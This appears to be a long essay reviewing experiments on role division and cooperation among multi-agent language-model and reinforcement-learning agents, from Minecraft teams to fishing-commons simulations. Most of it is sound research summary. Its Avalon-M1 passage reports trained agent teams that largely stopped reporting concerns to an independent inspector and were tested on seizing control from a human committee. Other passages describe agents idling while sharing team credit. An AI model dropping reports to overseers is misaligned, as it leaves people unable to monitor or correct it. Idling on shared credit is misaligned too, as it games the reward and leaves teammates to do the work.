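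The experiment has one advantage over a Minecraft village because goods called A, B and C aren't tied to familiar professions, so agents have fewer known roles to copy. A model may still have learned in training that specialization is useful.

### Four agents and a dragon

The Minecraft team that ran on Gemini 4 Argon had a single task, to defeat the Ender Dragon, which most players treat as the end of the game. The task took 27 hours and 14 minutes, and the four agents ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times. No human played or gave any input.

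The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game. It stated the objective, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and said that "the players decide how to share the work". A short note added that the agents were a team of four. No instructions mentioned particular roles, shared chests or rescuing teammates, but the agents' general instructions asked them to build reusable tools and record lessons in the team's shared memory.

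Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick suggested in the chat how to divide the work. Within a minute, another agent, auratian, replied with a different plan, and the team soon settled into separate tasks. Faldor and colleagues describe the agents' main contributions as follows.

| Agent | Early tasks | Later contributions |
|---|---|---|
| gyldenia | Found food, beds and flint | Helped build shelters for hunting; destroyed six of the ten crystals that healed the dragon |
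| janesick | Smelted iron and made tools | Found a fortress with materials the team needed; worked out where the portal to the dragon was |
| auratian | Prepared and lit the first portal | Helped build the shelters; found a way to reach the crystals |
| bulicame | Dug for diamonds | Helped build the shelters; recovered lost items; struck the final blow |

The early division made practical sense because preparing the portal required obsidian, a tool to light it and enough food to survive, and the agents could work on these at the same time. They lit the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes. Faldor and colleagues say that each agent settled into a role. The team clearly divided its tasks, but the later contributions look more like a series of temporary assignments than lasting roles. Gathering food and destroying crystals have little in common, and three of the four agents worked on the same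 shelters.

The agents exchanged 229 messages before the win, or about two per agent per hour. Some of these messages changed what a teammate did next. When auratian drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the final portal, janesick and auratian sent bulicame the items' exact location and the time they would vanish. Bulicame could recover them, whatever its usual work was, because it was eight metres from where auratian died. It collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare.

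Much of the remaining coordination took place through notes and code. The agents recorded the positions of chests, portals and dangers. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a fault in how the control software handled crafting. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs across all four agents. More than half of all programs (1,519) included a counter that made leftover code stop itself. The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs. They divided the work of solving problems in this way, since once one agent found a solution, the others didn't have to search for it again.

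The prompt explains why the agents shared work and kept common notes, but not why each agent took the task it did. Training text explains much of the plan. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model already knew a lot about Minecraft and its control software, and guides to the game describe which materials a player needs and in what order, so the agents had a ready-made list of jobs to divide. Chance is a poor explanation for the rescue or the shared code, because messages and later programs link one agent's actions to another's, but it could easily explain which agent became the toolmaker.

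Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 also defeated the dragon, on a harder setting. The team's victory therefore does not show that dividing the work was necessary. The single agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, whereas the team wrote its own programs, so the two runs are not a fair test of how much time four players saved. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run by the team. It was on Easy difficulty, and 22% of the team's programs ended in an error.

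### Runs that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would change only what agents are told about their neighbours. In a village like Project Sid's, the harness could replace those reports with reports from another run. The prompts would stay the same length and still mention farmers and miners, but they would describe the wrong village. If agents normally look for undone work in their own village, they should now leave needed work undone and duplicate each other's jobs. If seeing a variety of occupations is enough to make the model choose varied roles, the mix of roles should stay much the same.

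Researchers could also remove an agent halfway through a run. If a village's only farmer disappears and food begins to run out, a group that divides work according to need should produce a new farmer, preferably the agent that loses least by changing jobs. Agents acting out fixed characters would keep their existing jobs. Researchers could run a more exact version in Ji and colleagues' economy by moving the main producer of good B to another community, switching off learning by practice, and seeing whether the remaining agents spend more time producing B.

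Altera could measure the effect of its instructions by deleting the line about keeping a subgoal, and Faldor and colleagues could delete the one about sharing the work. If agents still divided their tasks, the wording would matter less. Measuring the effect of training text would require changing the world. A designer could rename the materials and alter the recipes so that the familiar sequence of farmer, miner and blacksmith no longer produced what the village needed. Agents would then have to develop useful new jobs from experience in that world.

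Repeat runs would show which parts of the pattern are reliable. For the Minecraft team, these should include runs without chat, runs without shared memory, and runs with one agent playing alone under the same instructions. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the four players' model use up to the win would cost about $520 at introductory list prices, so a modest series is affordable. They also kept every program from the existing run with its output. Sorting those programs by activity and comparing each agent's mix of activities in the first and second halves would show whether any agent had a lasting role.

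## How training on shared reward produces roles

The Minecraft agents ran on models whose weights didn't change, so an agent's role could last only as long as its prompts and notes supported it. Training can instead build a role into an agent's policy.

### Two agents and an orchard

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent acts on its own partial view of the world, and the reward depends on all the agents' combined actions. After a batch of episodes (complete runs of the game), the training algorithm adjusts the policies for the next batch. Unlike a lone learner, each agent faces an environment that changes with the other agents' policies, so a policy that worked in one batch may fail in the next, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

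Suppose two agents share an orchard beside a river that fills with dirt. In each round, an agent either cleans the river or harvests apples. If one cleans while the other harvests, the harvester picks 6 apples, but if both harvest, they share only 2 (these numbers are invented).

| First agent | Second agent | Individual rewards | Team reward, given to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvests | Harvests | 1 and 1 | 2 |
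| Cleans | Harvests | 0 and 6 | 6 |
| Harvests | Cleans | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| Cleans | Cleans | 0 and 0 | 0 |

With individual rewards, an agent gets a higher reward by harvesting, whatever the other agent does. Both agents learn to harvest and get 1 apple each, although taking turns at cleaning would give them an average of 3. With a team reward, each agent does best by taking whichever role, cleaning or harvesting, the other has not taken. The team reward is therefore highest when the agents take different roles, but it is the same whichever agent cleans.

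A small difference between the agents can determine which one cleans and which one harvests. If an agent's partner cleans with probability q, cleaning earns the team 6(1 − q) apples on average and harvesting earns 2 + 4q, so cleaning is better when q is below 0.4. Suppose that by chance the first agent cleans 45% of the time and the second 35%. Cleaning is then better for the first agent (3.9 apples against 3.4) and harvesting is better for the second (3.8 against 3.3), so the first learns to clean more and the second to harvest more. Each change strengthens the other agent's reason to continue, until one always cleans and the other always harvests.

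Two agents that share a policy and have no way to tell which is which can't take on separate roles like this. The best they can do is for each to clean 40% of the time, which yields 3.6 apples on average instead of 6.

### Who earned the reward

A team reward doesn't show which agent's actions produced it. *QLLM* (2025) describes this as the credit assignment problem. If a third agent stands idle in the orchard while the other two earn 6 apples, it also receives 6, and training may reinforce its idleness. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls this free-riding, or the lazy-agent problem. More training doesn't necessarily fix it, because once two agents do all the useful work, nothing the third tries will raise the score.

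One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it made. Without the cleaner, the harvester would have picked 2 apples instead of 6, so the cleaner contributed 4. Without the harvester, there would have been no apples, so the harvester contributed 6. The idle agent contributed 0. These contributions add up to more than the harvest because the 4 apples that required both the cleaner and the harvester are counted twice. In a long game, the designer has to estimate what would have happened without each agent, which is much harder than reading it from a table.

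This problem appears in experiments with language models. *LangMARL* (2026) reports that agents performed worse in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, when a shared reward replaced separate credit for each agent. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined pairs in which one agent planned and the other worked through the problem. After joint training, the second agent often returned blank text and contributed much less than its partner. This gap was absent or smaller before training. Instructions against trivial answers only partly fixed this.

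### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, is the best-known early example of teams learning from reward in a physical simulation. Teams of one to three AI hiders trained against one to three AI seekers among walls, movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, every hider received +1 per step if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using objects.

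After about 25 million episodes, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After about 100 million, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and by about 110 million, hiders had begun locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. By 380 million, seekers were riding on top of boxes to reach the shelters, which the simulator's physics allowed but the researchers had not expected. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building. The designers didn't need to plan a sequence of training tasks, because each side's success gave the other a new problem.

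Hiders also worked together, often bringing separate boxes to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues call this division of labour, but the hiders were largely doing the same job on different boxes, which doesn't require lasting roles.

### When different roles pay

A team reward doesn't always make specialists worthwhile. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) studied agents that each divide one unit of effort among several tasks. Suppose two agents face two tasks, each task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the team reward is the lower of the two scores. Two specialists earn 1, while two agents that split their effort equally earn 0.5. If a task's score is instead the average effort, both teams earn 0.5. Amir and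 colleagues prove more generally that identical agents can match specialists whenever concentrating effort in fewer agents never raises a task's score.

The layout of a world can have a similar effect. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, trained pairs of agents in 3,200 versions of Overcooked, a game in which cooks prepare and deliver soups. They estimated how much faster two all-round cooks would be than one. If cooking in the pot takes 40% of the work time and there are two pots, two cooks can work twice as fast as one. With one pot, they can double their speed only on the other 60% of the work, so together they are 1/(0.4 + 0.6/2), or 1.43, times as fast as one cook.

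Pairs specialised more when this predicted gain was small. The gain's correlation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agents' activities was −0.49, and −0.67 in a follow-up that kept all kitchens the same size. Pairs also specialised more in larger kitchens, even where all-round cooks would in theory have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that a narrow job is easier to learn when there is more to explore. A stable role is therefore not necessarily the best way to organise the work.

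### Cleaners, eaters and one agent that barely moved

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) used team reward to train language models with two to four billion parameters in three grid worlds with no human players. Without training, the models could not turn a goal into a sequence of moves. For example, in Cleanup, a larger version of the orchard and river, an untrained agent facing west fired its cleaning beam although the only visible dirt was to the north. The untrained agents chose that beam in 96% of their decisions.

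Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of options such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", each with a location. Ordinary code removed impossible options and carried out the one the agent chose. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted the options from the game's source code before training but was not used during play. Each agent had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed model that all the agents shared.

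In each training round for Cleanup, the program ran four episodes and calculated an advantage for each:

advantage = (R − μ) / σ

R is the team's total reward in that episode, μ is the average over the four episodes and σ is their standard deviation. If the four teams collected 60, 80, 100 and 120 apples, the advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every agent in an episode received the same advantage, and the algorithm used it to adjust each agent's adapter according to that agent's own choices. The algorithm did not estimate individual contributions, so an idle agent in the best episode got the same credit as a busy one.

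Seven agents played Cleanup for 150 steps. Apples grew only while the river was clean enough, and only eating apples added to the team's total. With the model Qwen3-4B, teams averaged 93 apples over five training runs, compared with none before training. In the run that Mao and Perrault examined for roles, the agents took on different roles without being assigned them. Three became eaters and collected about 57 to 60 apples each, three became cleaners and collected none, and one barely moved and acted as what they call a helper. Maps of the agents' movements showed the eaters in the orchard and the cleaners along the river.

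The split is good evidence that team reward can produce cleaners who gain nothing directly, but the details are less certain. Mao and Perrault checked the role assignment in only one training run. The eaters' counts add up to at least 171 apples, so they can't be from an average episode, which yields 93. It's also unclear whether the "helper" helps, since it barely moves. Removing it and measuring the harvest again would test this.

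Stable roles did not form when tests removed either the separate adapters or the action menu. When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.1 apples. Its score sometimes jumped to about 55 during training, then fell back when the agents all cleaned or all ate. The sample prompts number the agents, so one adapter could in principle have learned to give them different jobs, but it didn't. When agents had separate adapters but had to write out their actions instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, though the team still averaged 60. These comparisons also come from a single training run per version.

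### What happened when each cook worked alone

Mao and Perrault also trained pairs in two Overcooked kitchens, each with a barrier between the agents. In one, Asymmetric Advantages, each half contains everything needed to make soup. The trained pair delivered an average of 6.8 soups in 400 steps, compared with 0.2 for the untrained model with the same menu. But the agents never passed each other an item. One agent loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and also handled the later steps, while the other waited in about 72%.

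The researchers then ran each agent alone. One delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so each had learned the whole task. The researchers describe the pair as one worker and one idler, but the second agent may have done more than this implies, since the pair's average is closer to the sum of their solo scores than to the higher one. Either way, neither agent needed the other, so the high team reward was not evidence of cooperation.

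A measure of specialization could easily miss this, because if waiting counts as an activity, the two agents have very different activity profiles and so a high divergence. Running each agent alone tests whether they depend on each other, which is also the condition Softmax's proposal relies on.

In the second kitchen, Forced Coordination, one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. Neither agent could finish a soup without help, so each delivered none alone. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups on average and the untrained pair delivered none, which shows that training had taught the agents to pass items across the counter.

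The third world, Commons Harvest, has seven agents and six patches of apples. A patch can regrow only while it has at least one apple left. Untrained agents using the menu emptied all six patches by about step 200. After training, about 2.5 patches survived to step 400, because roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. The total harvest rose from 77 to 98 apples.

Mao and Perrault call the reward nearly flat and conclude that agents really did become more restrained, though the reward didn't reveal it. But a 28% rise is more than "nearly flat" suggests, and agents do earn more team reward over a whole episode by keeping patches alive. Waiting also doesn't prove that an agent was conserving anything, since an agent that has learned to be idle leaves apples untouched too. Restraint should be harder to learn when agents keep their own harvests, as they do in many of the fishing and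 harvesting dilemmas set for language-model agents.

### A company made of copies

The company General Reasoning applied the same principle to a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026). It trained the model in 147 environments, mainly for work such as software development, finance and research. The agents shared files and a message board, but the environments were work tasks, not inhabited worlds. Each organisation consisted only of copies of the model, with no humans.

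One copy of the model acts as chief executive. It receives the task, hires up to eight specialists and writes a description of each one's role. All copies use the same weights, without separate adapters, so their roles differ only through their instructions and the text they accumulate. Training gives every agent in an organisation the same advantage, based mainly on the total reward. A time limit makes parallel work useful, and a penalty for hiring too few agents encourages the model to work in teams.

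Over 200 training steps, the chief executive changed which roles it filled. The changes were clearest in software, where Zarov and colleagues compared training tasks with benchmarks the model had not trained on.

| Type of role | Change in share of hires, training tasks | Change in share of hires, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Building | −25.8 percentage points | −7.7 points |
| Lead | +11.5 points | +4.8 points |
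| Verification | +13.5 points | +5.1 points |

The changes in hiring carried over but were less than half as large. Plans changed more consistently. The share of opening plans that divided the program into components for different agents fell from 71% to 36% in training and from 62% to 17% on three held-out benchmarks. More plans instead had one agent write the main program while others tested and reviewed it.

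Leads also behaved differently from their colleagues in the activity logs. In software teams, the lead mainly built things the others relied on and did much less managing. Specialists read the lead's work record 15 times as often as another colleague's. The lead made twice as many tool calls for production as other specialists, and only 6.5% of its calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest.

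It is less clear that these roles improved the results. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, a single agent scored 48.3% and an organisation with up to eight hires scored 41.6%. On JobBench, a test of professional work, the organisation scored 37.0% and the single agent 21.4%. Across the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat a single agent, a single agent allowed to produce as much text made up about four fifths of the difference. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the calculated time. Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent with the same amount of computing power, so they can't separate the effect of learning to work as a team from that of training in general.

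They also acknowledge that the harness imposed a chief executive and that the model may have learned about roles from human text. The changes during training show that reward affected how often the model used roles, but not that the model invented them.

Avalon-M1 shows that a team can learn from shared reward without separate credit for each member, despite the problems in the smaller experiments. Scale may explain part of the difference. Zarov and colleagues compared episodes in groups of 16, with at least 200 groups in a batch, whereas Mao and Perrault compared four or six episodes in each round. With more episodes, an idle agent's undeserved credit is more likely to average out. Zarov and colleagues say their method needed large batches.

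### Why a trained role may not suit a new partner

Training rewards a policy for working with the partners it has during training. Suppose two pairs learn the orchard game separately. The first agent becomes the cleaner in one pair, and the second agent does in the other. Both pairs earn 6 apples. If the pairs then swap their second agents, all four agents keep doing what earned the highest reward in training. One new pair therefore has two cleaners and earns nothing, while the other has two harvesters and earns 2.

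The same could happen in Cleanup, where chance differences in the starting weights help decide which agent cleans. Mao and Perrault report no test with new partners. Such a test would combine agents from separate training runs and compare their harvest with the original teams' harvest. A mixed team could have seven cleaners. In Overcooked, an agent might wait at one part of the counter while its new partner leaves onions at another.

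Agents that take their roles from instructions should adapt more easily, because a chief executive can give a copy of Avalon-M1 a different job. Their willingness to cooperate may still depend on the situation. During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But in a separate public goods game, the average contribution rose to 81% of an agent's money at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about half. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

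Zarov and colleagues also tested groups of eight in a stag hunt, where choosing the stag earns a larger reward only if at least six agents do so, while choosing the hare guarantees a smaller one. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly stressed the safety of the guaranteed payoff but did not use more openly selfish language. All the agents were copies of the same model, so familiar partners were not enough to maintain cooperation under different rules.

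Loyalty within a team also doesn't guarantee openness to people outside it. In a test where agents could take control from a human committee, none did so at any stage of training. At step 50, agents in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or an appeal to the committee. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting may have fallen because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though they did not test that explanation. An unfamiliar human teammate would pose both problems, because the agents would not have trained with that person and the team reward may not include the person's interests.

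## Shared resources and rules: when cooperation holds

Agents that keep what they harvest have a reason to take more than their share, unlike the agents in Commons Harvest, which shared a team reward.

Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to that limit. If each fisher takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and grow back to 100, so they can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock runs out in the third month.

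| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Left in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Each fisher ends up with 32 tonnes, compared with 120 for a year at 10 tonnes a month.

A single fisher can still gain by overfishing. Suppose one takes 20 tonnes while the other four take 10 each. The lake starts the next month with 80 tonnes, and the group must leave 50 for it to refill, so each fisher can take only 6. Over the two months the overfisher gets 26 tonnes instead of 20, and the others get 16 each. The group loses 10 tonnes. As in the public goods game, the overfisher keeps the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the resulting cut in the next month's catch.

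### How well models manage the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns this lake into a simulation called GovSim. Each month, five agents running on the same model choose their catches in private. The program then reveals who took what, and the agents discuss it. A run lasts up to 12 months but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. The paper also presents the same mathematics as a shared pasture and a polluted river, with no human players in any of the three scenarios.

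GPT-4o groups did best, lasting the full year in 53.3% of runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4 Turbo. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never lasted the year, and four of those eight emptied the resource in the first month of every run.

Conversation helped agents limit their use of the shared resource. When agents run by the four models with the highest survival rates could not talk, they overused the resource by 22%. Just over half of what the agents said was negotiation, usually about a common limit, and almost all the rest was sharing information. Only 1% was excuses or punishment.

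Groups also lasted four months longer on average when Piatti and colleagues added one sentence telling each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based the sentence on universalization, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did that?" But it also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so the improvement may be due to that number as much as to the moral question. The models needed help calculating it, since they picked a sustainable harvest at most 30% of the time when choosing alone. Their ability to work out the limit while guessing what others would take accounted for 82% of the variation between models in survival time.

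Newer models do better, though not consistently. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests eight models from 2025 and 2026 in a successor to GovSim. Each agent needs 7 tonnes of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. On a lake with enough fish for everyone, all five agents survived 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs, and at least one survived in 72.5%. These figures can't be compared directly with GovSim's because of the survival requirement. Five of the eight models are the smaller versions in their families, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

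Groups running on Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted only 2.6 rounds on average. Groups running on Mistral Large 3 never overfished, and their lake lasted in every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived because the others caught less than they needed. With GPT-5.4 Mini, all five agents survived in every run.

### Reciprocity and gossip

Repeated meetings can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. Suppose an agent plays the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector) with a partner who cooperates until the agent defects, then defects in every later round. If each round has probability δ of being followed by another, always cooperating earns the agent an average total of 3/(1 − δ), while always defecting earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore earns more when δ is greater than 1/2.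 At δ = 0.8, cooperation earns 15 and defection earns 9.

Retaliating in kind works less well in a group, because a fisher who responds to overfishing by overfishing also harms those who kept to the limit. In GovSim, the agents mostly relied on talking instead. Piatti and colleagues tested this with a group of four GPT-4o agents, adding a newcomer after three months with instructions to maximise its own profit. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others discussed it. But overall the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. Punishing only the offender avoids harming the rest, which may be why contributions stayed high in Avalon-M1's public goods game when agents could punish each other.

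Gossip also lets a group single out the offender. In a donation game, one agent can give up c points to give another a larger benefit of b points, and the recipient may never be able to return the favour. Suppose that when an agent refuses to give, the next agent who could donate to it hears of the refusal with probability q and then refuses as well. The first agent saves c by refusing but loses q × b on average, so giving is the better choice when q is greater than c/b. If c is 1 and b is 3, the news must reach the next donor more than a third of the time for giving to be the better choice.

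In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played repeated donation games and posted short public messages about each other, ranging in tone from praise to mockery. According to the summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read each other's messages before deciding.

Some models cooperate regardless of incentives. In one condition, Zhu and colleagues count less cooperation as the better result, presumably because giving was not in an agent's interest there. Six of the eight models gave at most 2% of the time, but Llama 4 Maverick gave 54% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 96%. Cooperation by GPT-4o Mini is therefore poor evidence that gossip increases cooperation.

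*The Reciprocity Gradient* reviews studies in which people in laboratory games act on third-party reports, even unreliable ones. It also describes how reputation works less well when players hold private and partly mistaken information, because they disagree about who deserves help and some well-known rules for judging others stop being stable.

### Taxes and laws

A law can set a limit for everyone before anyone cheats. *Project Sid* tested whether agents follow a tax law and whether they can change it. Each run placed 25 taxpaying agents in a Minecraft world for 20 minutes, with no human participants. Every two minutes, the taxpayers received a signal to deposit 20% of their belongings in a community chest. Three other agents acted as influencers and argued either for or against taxation. Halfway through, an election-manager agent turned the residents' feedback into amendments, held a vote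 and updated the constitution.

Before the vote, the residents paid about 20% in tax, whichever side the influencers took. The influencers affected the residents' feedback and votes. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. In a control where Altera kept the constitution unchanged despite the feedback, payments stayed the same, which shows that the influencers changed payments through the law rather than by persuading individuals to disobey it.

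The effect depended on the agents' design. With the stripped-down baseline agents, tax payments rose after the vote under both kinds of influencer. Altera ran four simulations per condition. The measurements show that agents obeyed a written rule, but not whether the tax left the village better off, so they are weak evidence that voting solves a social dilemma.

Rehm measured that benefit. After each harvest, agents could propose a law as a short Python program, for example to cap catches or move savings between members. The simulation tested each proposal on a copy of the world and showed the agents a summary and a preview of its immediate effects. A law took effect if a majority voted for it. A run counted as a success if the lake lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled members.

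| Model (five runs per condition) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 52.5% | 75% |

The overall gain is encouraging but uncertain. It no longer counts as statistically significant once Rehm corrects for having run six such tests.

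Laws hardly helped when the lake could not feed everyone. In the harshest version, its capacity fell to 56 tonnes, which allows a sustainable catch of 28 tonnes. That is exactly enough for four agents, but all five need 35. Only one of 40 groups with laws reached the end without starvation. Agents often proposed expelling members, but across all versions, only 1.6% of proposals whose preview identified someone for removal passed.

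Rehm then repeatedly asked agents to vote on the same expulsion law, varying when it took effect. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview showed an immediate removal by name, and 55% when the removal was delayed to a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Most of them had understood the delayed law, since two thirds of their explanations mentioned the removal. When the ballot for the delayed law also said who would be removed, approval was 33%.

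Other changes helped more than voting did. A shared treasury of 100 units raised success on the poorest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and nearly all the successful groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason at greater length also raised success to 27.5%, but every successful group expelled at least one member. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised success only to 15%.

The agents' willingness to be expelled also depended heavily on the prompt. On the poorest lake, they voted for their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

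### One trained member who persuades the others

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed one agent, trained to argue for cooperation, among agents without this training. The agents played the Red-Black Game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two teams of five play ten rounds. Before each choice, team members speak in turn and then decide by majority vote. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count for 3, 5 and 10 times as much, which makes betrayal more tempting.

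Hsing and colleagues generated 10,000 games with the larger model Kimi-K2, selected examples of principled arguments for cooperation and used them to train the smaller Qwen3-14B. They call the resulting agent a seed. In scenarios it had not trained on, teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds without a seed, 62.2% with one seed and 95.6% with five.

The seed's arguments account for much of this effect. When it could only announce its vote, cooperation fell to 38%, so about a third of the gain remained. A single agent trained on ordinary reasoning examples also raised cooperation, to 41%, but adding more such agents did not raise it further. Training in general therefore cannot explain the high rates with several seeds, but it is less clear how much of the first seed's effect comes from its special training.

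The seeds' influence partly persisted after they were removed. Teams with one seed had reached a cooperation rate of 92.6%, which fell to 64.3% when Hsing and colleagues replaced the seed with an untrained agent. The remaining agents could still see a record of earlier outcomes, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern without adopting the seed's reasons.

Hsing and colleagues then moved the seed's model to Sugarscape, a grid world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Half the agents use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly, so they need to trade, but an agent can agree to a trade and then break the agreement. All the agents had instructions to exploit others. When all 100 ran on the trained model, 91.5% of their encounters ended in a completed trade and 85% of the agents survived. With the original model, the figures were 21.6% and 13%.

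This shows that the training carried over to a different world, but it does not show that one seed persuaded a population. Hsing and colleagues separately tested trained agents with altruistic instructions among neutral ones. The trained agents traded well with their neutral neighbours, but trades among the neutral agents did not improve consistently. Those trades succeeded 34.8% of the time without any trained agents, 30.2% when two fifths of the population were trained, and 38.2% when half were. In the Red-Black Game, every teammate hears the seed's argument, but a Sugarscape agent talks to one partner at a time and may have learned to distrust others before it meets a trained one.

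The same method can spread defection. One agent trained to argue against cooperation cut the cooperation rate of a group running on a Llama model from 62% to 13%. A group that is open to persuasion is therefore also easier to turn against cooperation. All the participants in these experiments were AI agents.

### Cooperating regardless of the stakes

High cooperation is less impressive if agents would contribute whatever the circumstances. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether they would, using a collective-risk dilemma. Six agents each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everything they have left with probability p.

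If each agent pays 20, the group reaches its target and each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group should therefore pay nothing when p is below 0.5 and 120 when p is above 0.5. At zero risk, a contribution reduces the contributor's savings and helps nobody.

Four of the five models still contributed at zero risk, about as much as at any other risk level. In earlier human experiments with the same rules, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Huynh and colleagues then gave the agents a more neutral prompt that also said only their own payoff mattered. The table shows the average amount each agent paid over the game.

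| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own payoff stated as the goal | 10% risk, same goal | 90% risk, same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Once the goal was stated, most models stopped paying or paid much less when there was no risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna also paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Claude and Gemini paid about 20 at both, which extreme caution could explain, but caution can't explain their contributions at zero risk under the original prompt. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the more profitable strategy and changed their answers with the risk, but their play under the original prompt hardly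 changed. The agents had to add up the pool themselves, so arithmetic errors may explain some payments they made after reaching the target, but not the payments at zero risk.

A fixed habit can work well among copies of the same model but fail with other partners. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, usually with each agent contributing exactly its fair share. Qwen agents tended to contribute nothing in the last round, and when one replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. A group of Claude agents, which contributed slightly more than necessary, could cover the shortfall.

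Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, found an even clearer case of agents following a script. They told groups of four agents that they shared a limited stock. In one condition, an agent had to withdraw at least 13.75 units per period on average to stay solvent. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew an average of 13.4, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt. Their restraint helped nobody, because the program granted every request in full and no agent's withdrawals affected another's. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the agents faced no real dilemma. They argue that language models learn to predict text about cooperation without having anything at stake, but their experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as that the agents believed the stock was shared.

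### Why a realistic average can mislead

Groups of LLM agents can resemble human groups even when the individual agents behave differently from people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people from an earlier experiment, who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The agents played under the same rules but never with people.

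Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with a Llama 4 model because its average cooperation was closest to that of the human groups, so some of its resemblance to them comes from this choice. As in the human groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. It also reached similar levels on a regular grid, where each player had four neighbours, and on an irregular network.

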